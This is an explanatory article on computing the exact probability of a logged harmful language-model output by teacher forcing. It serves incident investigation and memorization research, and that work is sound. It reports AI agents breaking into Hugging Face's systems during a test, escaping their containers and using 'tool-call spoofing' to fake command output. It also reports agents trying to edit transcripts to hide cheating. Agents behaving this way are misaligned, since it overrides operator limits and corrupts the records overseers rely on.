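# Scoring the exact probability of a logged harmful language model output with teacher forcing

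## What does it mean to score a logged output, and why would an investigator do it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software that runs it picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are language models that can also run commands, browse the web or send messages. When such a system produces something harmful, the operator often has a log of it. An investigator who also has the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes) can put the recorded text back through the model and read off the probability of each piece of the output. The product of those probabilities is the probability of that exact output, and the natural logarithm of the product is the output's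 score.

The logged output is the recorded text. Its probability is defined only relative to a context, which is everything the model was given before it wrote the output: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any tool results, and the formatting symbols that separate speakers' turns. For example, "Deleting the production database now" may be close to certain after a request to delete the production database, but it is extremely unlikely after a question about the weather.

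### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer, a separate program with fixed rules, splits the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a control symbol, such as the mark that ends a reply. Each token has its own number, called the token ID, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the standard description of a single step. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 1, an early open-weight model family from Meta, that means 32,000 logits at each step. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a likelier token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

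$$p(v) = \frac{e^{y_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{y_u}}$$

Here $y_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.72.

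A language model computes token probabilities using exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some probability at every step and the model could in principle produce any text. A single harmful output is therefore very little evidence of how readily the model produces such text.

The probabilities from this formula form the raw distribution. Operators usually adjust it before drawing a token, for instance by sharpening it or cutting off the least likely tokens, and the result is the sampling distribution.

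### Generation by sampling

To generate text, the software draws one token at random from the sampling distribution and appends it to the context. The model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the software draws again. This repeats until the software draws the token that ends the reply or reaches a length limit. In the toy vocabulary above, about one draw in eleven gives the least likely token. Each new distribution depends on the tokens already drawn, so two runs from the same prompt can differ at a single token and end as quite different replies.

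Cooper and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and examined the model's possible continuations, with each token drawn from the 40 most probable. Three continuations, all close to the novel's wording, had probabilities of 0.1477, 0.1431 and 0.0671. The second was the novel's exact text, so someone who ran the prompt repeatedly would get it about once in seven tries. Greedy decoding, which always takes the single most probable token, would never produce it, because the greedy continuation differs slightly from the book.

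That example comes from research on memorized training text, where the concerns are copyright and privacy. An incident investigator has a similar problem, but starts with text the model has already produced once and wants to know how probable it was.

### Teacher forcing

Cooper and colleagues computed the figure of 0.1431 directly by teacher forcing, rather than by running the prompt thousands of times and counting. Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and reading the probability it gives to each next token, instead of letting it generate.

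Teacher forcing works like generation, except that the token added to the context at each step comes from the logged output instead of a random draw. The investigator supplies the context, reads the probability of the first logged token, appends that token even if another was more likely, reads the probability of the second, and continues to the end of the output. Because no tokens are sampled, a second run gives the same result, apart from small numerical differences.

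On current models, scoring a logged output takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over the text. The distribution at each position depends only on the tokens before it, and those are already known, so the network can compute the distributions for all positions together. It can't do this when generating text, because the software must draw the ninth token before the network can compute the distribution for the tenth.

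The term "teacher forcing" goes back to work in the late 1980s on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry an internal state from step to step. A partly trained network makes mistakes, and if each mistake becomes the next input, the network learns from an incorrect history for the rest of the sequence. Researchers therefore fed in the correct element, the "teacher" signal, at every step instead of the network's own output. Basic training of a language model on ordinary text still uses this method. The model receives real text, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Scoring a log uses the same probability calculation without changing the weights.

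### Log-probability, surprisal and nats

Products of many probabilities soon become too small to read or even to store on a computer, so researchers work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is zero for a certainty and negative for anything less. Surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed, so that an improbable token has a high surprisal. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. (Some software uses logarithms to base 2, and the unit is then the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

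| Probability of the token | Log-probability | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one in two) | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 (one in ten) | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 (one in a hundred) | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 (one in a million) | −13.82 | 13.82 |

Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30 nats of surprisal. An output's total surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because its probability is the product of their probabilities. For example, a three-token output with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 has a probability of 0.0005, a total surprisal of 7.60 nats and a score of −7.60. The whole *Gatsby* passage has a probability of 0.1431 and a score of −1.94, which is remarkably high for a passage of prose and a sign that the model had memorized it.

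### The investigator's question

Suppose that an agent, asked to tidy up some files, deletes a customer's records. The log records the command, but not whether the model gave it a probability of 0.4 at that point or produced it by an unlucky draw at one in 100,000. If the same situation arose a million times, the higher probability would mean about 400,000 deletions and the lower about ten. Even ten is too many, but the two problems need different fixes. At 0.4, the model's ordinary behaviour in that situation is at fault, whereas at one in 100,000, stricter limits on improbable tokens might remove most of the risk.

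The investigator wants to know whether the output was a rare accident of sampling or something the model was likely to generate in that context.

How probable an output was is a narrower question than why the model produced it. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone is not enough to conclude that a model is misaligned (knowingly working against its developer's intent), since the model may have had benign reasons. It calls the follow-up work of investigating those reasons "model forensics". The motive matters in practice because, according to the post, a model that subverts a rule on purpose will get around a simple text filter, so the developer needs sturdier and more expensive measures. A score can test the claim that the output was a fluke, but it cannot settle the motive, because deliberate sabotage and an honest misunderstanding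 can each have a high or low probability in context.

The investigator can run that test either by scoring the recorded text once or by restoring the context, having the model generate many new replies and counting how many are harmful. Scoring takes little compute and gives a definite figure even for an event too rare to turn up in any practical number of runs. Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an output with a probability of 0.01 at least once; by the same formula, an output with a probability of one in a million needs about three million. But scoring covers only one exact wording. The score leaves out the probability that the model would have deleted the records with a slightly different command, whereas repeated sampling can capture that and anything else the model might have done. Sampling requires only the ability to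 run the model in the restored context, while scoring requires the token probabilities, which in practice means having the weights or an interface that reports probabilities for text the investigator supplies.

### What investigators have asked for, and what they got

Calls for this kind of work became more specific in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. On July 28, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a proposal for investigating such events. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. METR's Frontier Risk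 Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

In the proposed investigations, investigators would examine the scope and character of the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other instances, and whether it would have gone further under other circumstances. They would also examine the root cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR asks for complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the means to search the training data for similar episodes. It also asks that outsiders be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar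 situations.

The last request matters most for scoring, because an investigator cannot score an output without permission to run the model. That permission would provide most of what scoring requires, but it does not by itself include permission to read token probabilities, which The Decoder's account of the proposal does not mention.

METR's first big case shows how easily an investigator can fail to get the access that scoring requires. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26. The investigators had two main sources of data, both text: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. About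 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model that METR could not query. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had closed it to its own researchers too. For the great majority of the transcripts, METR therefore had the logged output but no way to score it. Three topics from the July proposal also fell outside the agreed scope: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

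The companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, and that both companies have promised to take in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the firm. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

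In the Hugging Face case, the lack of a score probably mattered little, at least for deciding whether the agents' behavior was an accident. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The agents were in contact with one another, so they are not 533 independent samples, and some may have taken part only briefly. Even so, it is clear without token probabilities that an agent in that position would usually join. When an incident leaves a single transcript, the investigator has no such count, only one output, its context and perhaps the model that produced it.

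## How is the score computed from the recorded conversation?

The score rests on a rule of elementary probability: the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Write $c$ for the context and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the logged output. For the first two tokens,

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid c) = p(y_1 \mid c)\; p(y_2 \mid c, y_1)$$

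Repeating the step for every further token gives the chain rule for the whole output:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$\text{score} = \log p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The chain rule is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, because each factor is conditional on everything before it. A language model computes these factors directly, one per step, so multiplying them involves no approximation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), a paper on memorized training text, calls the product a closed form (an exact formula) for the probability that a model leaks a passage verbatim. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues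 (2026) write the same product with an extra symbol for the decoding policy, since temperature and similar settings change every factor. The score defined above uses the raw distribution.

### A five-token example

Suppose an administrator asks a company's assistant what to do about a server whose disk is nearly full. The assistant replies "Delete the backup now". The administrator does so, and the backup turns out to have been the only copy of some important data. The investigator scores the reply and gets these values:

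| Token | Probability given everything before it | Log-probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete" | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| " the" | 0.6 | −0.51 | −4.42 |
| " backup" | 0.9 | −0.11 | −4.53 |
| " now" | 0.5 | −0.69 | −5.22 |
| end-of-turn | 0.95 | −0.05 | −5.27 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.00513, so the model would give exactly this reply about once in 195 tries. The score is −5.27, and the first token accounts for 3.91 of the 5.27 nats. Once the model has opened with "Delete", the other four tokens have a combined probability of 0.26, so it would finish with this exact sentence about one time in four.

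### The procedure

To get those values from a log, the investigator does the following:

1. Run the recorded messages through the model's chat template to rebuild the context, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. Append the logged output, preferably as the token IDs that the software drew at the time, since one text can correspond to several token sequences.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
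4. At each position of the output, look up the log-probability of the token that actually came next.
5. Add up these values for the tokens that the model wrote, and for no others.

The first step, which needs the most care, is to convert the chat log into the sequence of tokens the model received. The log usually holds a list of messages, each with some text and a role such as "user" or "assistant", as Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* describes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every model of this kind continues a single sequence of tokens, whether or not its developer trained it for chat. A chat template is a small program that turns the list into that sequence and inserts the control symbols between turns. Formats differ between models, and a developer may change a template between versions, so the investigator needs the template from the time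 of the incident.

Small template errors are easy to make. Some tokenizers add a start symbol automatically, and a template normally includes one already, so an investigator who formats the text before tokenizing it will get the symbol twice unless they switch off the automatic one. Hugging Face warns that such duplicates hurt a model's performance. Some templates write the current date into the system prompt, so if a July conversation is reconstructed in October, the prompt will contain a different date. If the investigator forgets the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model puts most of its probability on control symbols at that point, and "Delete" gets a probability near zero.

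Step 4 involves an offset of one position. After processing each token, the network returns a row of logits for the token that follows it. If the context in the example is 200 tokens long, "Delete" is token 201 and the end-of-turn symbol is token 205. The probability of "Delete" is in row 200, the row for the last token of the context. The probability of " the" is in row 201, and so on up to the end-of-turn symbol in row 204. The investigator discards row 205, which is for whatever would follow the reply. Someone who looks up "Delete" in row 201 by mistake gets the probability that the model would write "Delete" a second time. The program would run without an error and return a plausible-looking negative number.

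A simple test catches most such mistakes. The investigator has the model generate a short reply, saves the raw probability of each token as the software draws it, and then scores the reply from its log. The two sets of probabilities should match except for small numerical differences.

The individual values are worth saving along with the total, because adding up those for any part of the output gives that part's score, given what came before it, without running the model again.

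### Which tokens to include

The sum includes the end-of-turn token because the model produced it like any other token. Without it, the product in the example is 0.0054, which is the probability that a reply begins with "Delete the backup now". That probability also covers safer advice, such as "Delete the backup now that you have checked the new copy". Many logging systems strip the end-of-turn token, so the investigator has to put it back. But if the reply stopped because it reached a length limit, the model never produced that token, and the sum should not include it.

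Many current models write a passage of reasoning before the visible reply, and users often don't see it. Those tokens are also the model's own. If $r$ is the reasoning and $y$ the reply, the chain rule gives

$$p(r, y \mid c) = p(r \mid c)\; p(y \mid c, r)$$

The two factors are best reported separately because they can differ a great deal. Suppose, in a variant of the example, the model first reasons at length and concludes that it should recommend deleting the backup. The probability of "Delete" after that conclusion might be 0.97. With the other four tokens unchanged, the reply has a score of −1.39 and a probability of about one in four. Anything unusual would then have happened in the reasoning, so the investigator should look there.

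Leaving the reasoning out and scoring the reply straight after the user's question doesn't solve the problem. It gives the probability that the model would reply this way without having reasoned, which is a situation that never arose. The probability of the reply whatever the reasoning is a different quantity again, a sum over every passage of reasoning that the model could have written:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid c)\; p(y \mid c, r)$$

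Nobody can compute this sum in full, but the investigator can estimate it by sampling many passages of reasoning and averaging the reply's probability given each one. Some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and an outside investigator can't calculate either factor correctly from that summary alone.

An agent's log also contains text that the model did not write. A typical episode alternates between commands from the model and results from tools, such as a list of files or the contents of a web page. If the model's contributions are $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k$ and the results are $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_k$, the score is

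$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid c, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, o_{i-1})$$

The probabilities of the model's tokens are conditioned on the tool results, but the tool results add no terms of their own to the score. The investigator runs the model over the whole log, marks which tokens the model wrote, and sums the log probabilities of only those tokens. Including the tool results would swamp the score with terms that have nothing to do with the model's choices. For example, a random file name of eight hexadecimal characters would lower the log probability by at least 22 nats on average under any model, because random characters can't be predicted. That is four times the total for "Delete the backup now".

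The score is the probability that the model would write all those commands if the tools returned those results at every stage. The probability of the whole episode would also depend on how likely those results were, since the files could have had other names and the web page could have been down.

The same rule covers any other text the model did not generate, including messages from other agents and text that the operator's software inserted at the start of the assistant's turn. In the Hugging Face incident, each message on the agents' board was output for the agent that wrote it and context for every agent that read it.

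### What memorization researchers have done with it

Researchers who study memorized training text have developed this calculation the furthest. In their older yes-or-no test, they gave the model the opening of a training passage (the prefix), generated a continuation by greedy decoding, and checked whether it exactly matched the rest of the passage (the suffix).

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes or no with the probability of the suffix. They computed it by teacher forcing, one token at a time, and adjusted every distribution for the sampling settings. If a suffix has probability $p$, the number of tries $n$ needed for a chance $q$ of producing it at least once is

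$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

In the backup example, an investigator would need about 580 replies for a 95 percent chance of getting the logged one again.

Hayes and colleagues also checked the computed probabilities against sampled outputs. They used the open model Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the frequency of exact matches agreed with the computed probabilities. This is good evidence that the method works for probabilities large enough to test with 1,000 samples. Testing a probability of one in a billion this way is impractical, so the investigator has to rely on the arithmetic.

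The main experiment by Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. Each prefix and suffix was 50 tokens long, and sampling chose from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3 percent of the suffixes, but sampling could reproduce up to 9.04 percent with enough tries. The figures for the 12-billion-parameter model were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. Testing each prefix once with greedy decoding therefore missed most of the text that the models could reproduce. In their conclusion, Hayes and colleagues suggest that others could use the method to measure the risk of any target text, including harmful content, which is close to what an incident investigator wants to do.

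In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute needed for the calculation and used it on a much larger scale. They scored each passage in a single forward pass instead of token by token, which was faster than generating even one greedy continuation. Using 200 books and 14 open-weight models, they moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and scored the second half of every window given the first half. *The Great Gatsby* alone has about 27,000 such windows. The project took more than 3,000 experiments and 394 days of GPU time.

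Sampling would have been impractical at this scale. The researchers counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. It takes about 3,000 continuations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a suffix at that threshold at least once, so covering *Gatsby* by sampling would take about 80 million continuations for a single model.

A 50-token suffix reaches the threshold of 0.1 percent only if its tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87 percent. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a later and larger Llama model. For that model, 91 percent of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in at least one suffix with a probability of 1 percent or more, and 43 percent lay in a suffix with a probability of at least 50 percent. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, 0.38 percent of the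 text met the 1 percent threshold. Across a random sample of the books in the training data, an average of about 0.6 percent of sequences met the 0.1 percent threshold, so an average can be very misleading about a single work.

To check that high probabilities came from memorization, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the model was trained. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix had a probability above $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. So ordinary new prose still falls far below the threshold, even though a capable model would predict it fairly well.

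The 2026 paper by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues requires this kind of check. It counts a probability as evidence of memorization only if it exceeds what the model gives to comparable text that it cannot have memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token suffixes from books, this gave thresholds from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, many orders of magnitude below 0.1 percent. For short texts, the comparison can instead show that a model reproduces some text without having memorized it. OLMo 2 32B, another open model, reproduced 10-token endings from Wikipedia articles outside its training data about 24 percent as often as endings from articles inside it.

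An incident investigator can reuse the memorization researchers' calculation unchanged, but not their thresholds. The researchers chose their cutoffs to test whether a probability is too high to result from ordinary prediction. Nobody has calibrated a cutoff for deciding that a model was likely to produce an output. The researchers also study texts whose exact wording matters, whereas harmful advice is just as harmful with a few words changed.

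### When part of the context is missing

Memorization researchers know exactly what context the model received because they choose the prefixes themselves, but an incident investigator has to recover it from a log. Any mistake in the recovered context won't be apparent from the result, because the calculation returns a correct probability for whatever context the investigator supplies.

In the backup example, suppose that the original system prompt told the assistant to suggest removing old backups whenever a disk was nearly full. If the log lacks the system prompt, the probability of "Delete" may fall from 0.02 to 0.0005. Or suppose that the log contains an edited version of the user's question, which now calls the backup obsolete. Then the probability may rise to 0.3. Keeping the other four tokens fixed for simplicity, the results are:

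| Context that the investigator supplies | Probability of "Delete" | Score | Frequency of the exact reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.02 | −5.27 | 1 in 195 |
| System prompt missing | 0.0005 | −8.96 | 1 in 7,800 |
| User's question altered | 0.3 | −2.56 | 1 in 13 |

Leaving out the system prompt makes the reply look like a rare accident, and the investigation then misses the operator's instruction. If the altered question is used, the reply looks like reasonable advice to someone who wanted the backup deleted.

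Earlier text can greatly affect the probability of what follows. In the books study by Cooper and colleagues, suffixes at or above the 0.1 percent probability threshold covered about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* for Llama 3.1 70B when the prefixes were 50 tokens long. Lengthening the prefixes to 800 tokens, with the same model and novel, raised the coverage to nearly 80 percent.

Unrelated text in the context has a smaller effect, at least for memorized passages. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to score 32-token suffixes from 50,000 passages of web text. They scored each suffix after its prefix alone, then with a related document before the prefix, and then with an irrelevant one. The added documents changed the log-probabilities most when the prefix was only 32 tokens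 long, and much less at 128 tokens. The researchers counted a suffix as exposed if its score was above −16, an average of −0.5 nats per token. Almost all the suffixes that crossed this threshold when a document was added had already been close to it. More fell below it than rose above it, but some suffixes were exposed only when a document was added.

That stability probably doesn't carry over to logged incidents. A memorized passage is stored in the model's weights, so its opening words are enough to make the rest probable, whereas the probability of a command to delete a backup depends mainly on the conversation. The parts of a log that tend to be missing, such as the system prompt and the reasoning, are also far more relevant to the output than a randomly chosen document. Satvaty and colleagues did not test anything like this, but leaving out those parts is likely to have a larger effect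 on an incident's score than the one they measured.

An output can have a high probability because the context already contains it. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages, it did so equally well for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. A harmful message will also have a high probability if a user dictated it or an agent copied it from a malicious web page. If the log omits that page, the probability computed from the log will be low, and the investigator will see no cause for the message.

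Long agent runs are also difficult to score because the software around a model has to drop or summarize earlier material when a run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. In the Hugging Face case, many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The context of a late action is whatever remained when the model took it, which may be much less than everything above it in the log. To score the action, the investigator needs to know what the software removed and when.

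### When the record is false

The Hugging Face agents also tried hard to falsify their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to see whether they had solved their hacking tasks in the intended way. Over several days they developed a technique that METR calls tool-call spoofing. An agent broke out of its container, the closed environment in which it ran commands, and replaced part of the system that executed them. It could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, an agent issued a command that should have printed REAL and then paused, but the command printed SPOOFTEST and finished immediately.

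METR found spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because AI agents did the searching and METR knows of cases they missed, including spoofing by the agent that founded the message board. All the spoofing METR found consisted of small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

When a tool call is spoofed, the transcript is wrong about which command ran on the machine, but the agent's tokens can still be scored correctly. According to METR, the technique did not let an agent see any output that is absent from its transcript. The agent had the word SPOOFTEST in its context when it wrote its next tokens, so scoring those tokens in that context gives the right probability. However, the investigator could score the wrong tokens. If an agent writes a harmless command and a harmful one runs in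 its place, the probability of the harmless command is irrelevant. The investigator should instead score the earlier steps in which the agent set up the swap, which METR reports are visible in the transcripts.

Editing a transcript afterwards is a more serious problem, because the recorded context then differs from the one the model had. Some agents had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and wanted to edit the transcript to erase the evidence. They found logs inside their containers that they could change, but METR's transcripts did not come from those logs. METR saw no successful edit of the real transcripts up to July 13, but it could not rule one out, partly because OpenAI reports that the agents broke into more of its infrastructure during the following week.

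Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of the agent's activity, and an unknown number ended early. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the action behind each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Some of the gaps came from container resets, which wiped recent activity from the transcript but also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. The missing text was therefore missing from the model's context too, so an investigator could still score what the agent wrote afterwards, although the wiped actions are lost. If text is missing for any other reason, the model probably had context that the investigator lacks, and every score after the gap is for the wrong context. The best protection is for the operator to save the model's exact input tokens at each step, somewhere the agent cannot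 reach.

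## Is the recomputed number the probability with which the output was sampled?

The recomputed number usually differs from the probability with which the output was sampled. The score defined above comes from the raw distribution, but the software drew the output from the sampling distribution, after applying the operator's decoding settings. An investigator who knows the settings can reapply them, but some numerical difference will remain because the recomputation rarely runs on the same hardware and software, and under the same load, as the original. For a single token, the settings usually matter far more than this numerical difference, since they can lower the token's probability by a factor of nearly thirty or make it zero.

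### Temperature and truncation

Temperature is a positive number $T$ by which the software divides every logit before the softmax. Hayes and colleagues give the formula:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{y_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the raw distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The adjusted probabilities can be calculated from the raw ones alone, by raising each to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results.

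In the backup example, the reply began with "Delete", which had a raw probability of 0.02. If the only alternatives at that position were "Keep" at 0.70 and "Check" at 0.28, a temperature of 0.5 would square all three probabilities, because the exponent is 2. The results are 0.49 for "Keep", 0.0784 for "Check" and 0.0004 for "Delete", which sum to 0.5688. Dividing by that sum gives "Delete" a probability of about 0.0007, or one draw in 1,400 instead of one in 50.

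Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software keeps a set $S$ of tokens, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$p_S(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)} \text{ for } v \in S, \qquad p_S(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With top-k sampling, $S$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens. With top-p sampling, the software goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the combined probability reaches a chosen limit $P$. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the tokens in order of probability, it keeps the first $m$ of them, where

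$$m = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} p(v_i) \geq P \Big\}$$

With a limit of 0.95, "Keep" alone is not enough at 0.70, but adding "Check" brings the total to 0.98. The software stops there, so it can never draw "Delete".

| Setting | "Keep" | "Check" | "Delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.138 | 0.0007 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.555 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
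| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

When an operator combines settings, the investigator needs to know the order in which the software applies them as well as their values. For example, suppose the operator uses temperature 2 with top-p 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, "Keep" and "Check" add up to only 0.906, which is below the 0.95 cutoff, so "Delete" stays in with a probability of 0.094. If it applies top-p first, it removes "Delete".

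Operators have other ways to change the distribution. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A logit bias adds a fixed number to the logits of tokens the operator has chosen. If the operator forces an output format, such as valid JSON, the software removes every token that would break the format. Removing those tokens can raise a harmful token's probability well above its raw value. For example, if the format allowed only "Check" or "Delete" at the first position, the probability of "Delete" would rise from 0.02 to 0.067.

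An investigator can't work out the sampling probability of an output from its raw score, because the adjustment at each position depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. In the backup example, " the" had a raw probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5 this becomes 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.4, but 0.99 if forty tokens have 0.01 each. So the program has to apply the sampling settings to the full row of logits at every position before it reads off the logged token's probability.

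Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it can give a text a probability of zero even though sampling produces that text quite often, as with the *Gatsby* passage. In another such passage, from Hayes and colleagues, a single token was the model's second choice, and sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most likely tokens had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole text.

The sampling distribution gives the better estimate of how often the incident would recur under the same settings. The raw score is still worth reporting, because another operator may run the same model at a higher temperature. The gap between the two can also reveal a fault outside the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks and systematically kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English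 sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters back. A raw score would correctly show that the model gave those characters a very low probability, but they appeared because of the fault in the sampler.

### When a logged token has probability zero

If a single token has a recomputed probability of zero, the whole output has a probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, even though the log records that the software produced that token. The likely explanations are that the investigator has the wrong settings, the record is wrong, the model is a different version, or a small numerical difference moved the token across the cutoff.

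Numerical differences give a few sampled tokens a recomputed probability of zero even when everything else is right. Karvonen and colleagues generated between about 380,000 and 800,000 tokens per setup with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then ran the text back through the model at the reference settings of temperature 1, top-k 50 and top-p 0.95, and counted the tokens that truncation would have removed.

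| Setup that generated the text | Tokens with probability zero on replay |
|---|---|
| Reference settings, various hardware and software | 0.01 to 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.40 to 0.85% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.85 to 1.14% |
| Top-p 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the correct setups gave a zero for 0.04 to 0.05 percent of tokens. At 0.05 percent, a 1,000-token output has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one zero, if the tokens are independent. With 4-bit weights, the same output would contain about nine zeros. Nine zeros in an output of this length would therefore be a reason to doubt the log, but a single zero is not.

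In a short output, the investigator can check how far the token was from the cutoff. With top-p 0.95, "Delete" would survive only if the combined probability of "Keep" and "Check" fell from 0.98 to below 0.95. That would require the logit of "Delete" to rise by about 0.95, far more than ordinary numerical noise, so the investigator should suspect the settings, the record or the model version. With top-p 0.98, the combined probability would equal the limit exactly, and a tiny rounding difference would determine whether "Delete" had a probability of 0.02 or zero. The investigator should then report the raw probability and note that the token was right at the cutoff.

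The absence of zeros doesn't confirm the settings. The text generated with top-p 0.85 contained none, because a token that passes a narrow limit also passes a wider one. The mismatch was still detectable from the text's average surprisal, which for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.37 nats per token, compared with 0.50 or 0.51 for text generated under the reference settings.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

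Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes 1.0 in that format. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

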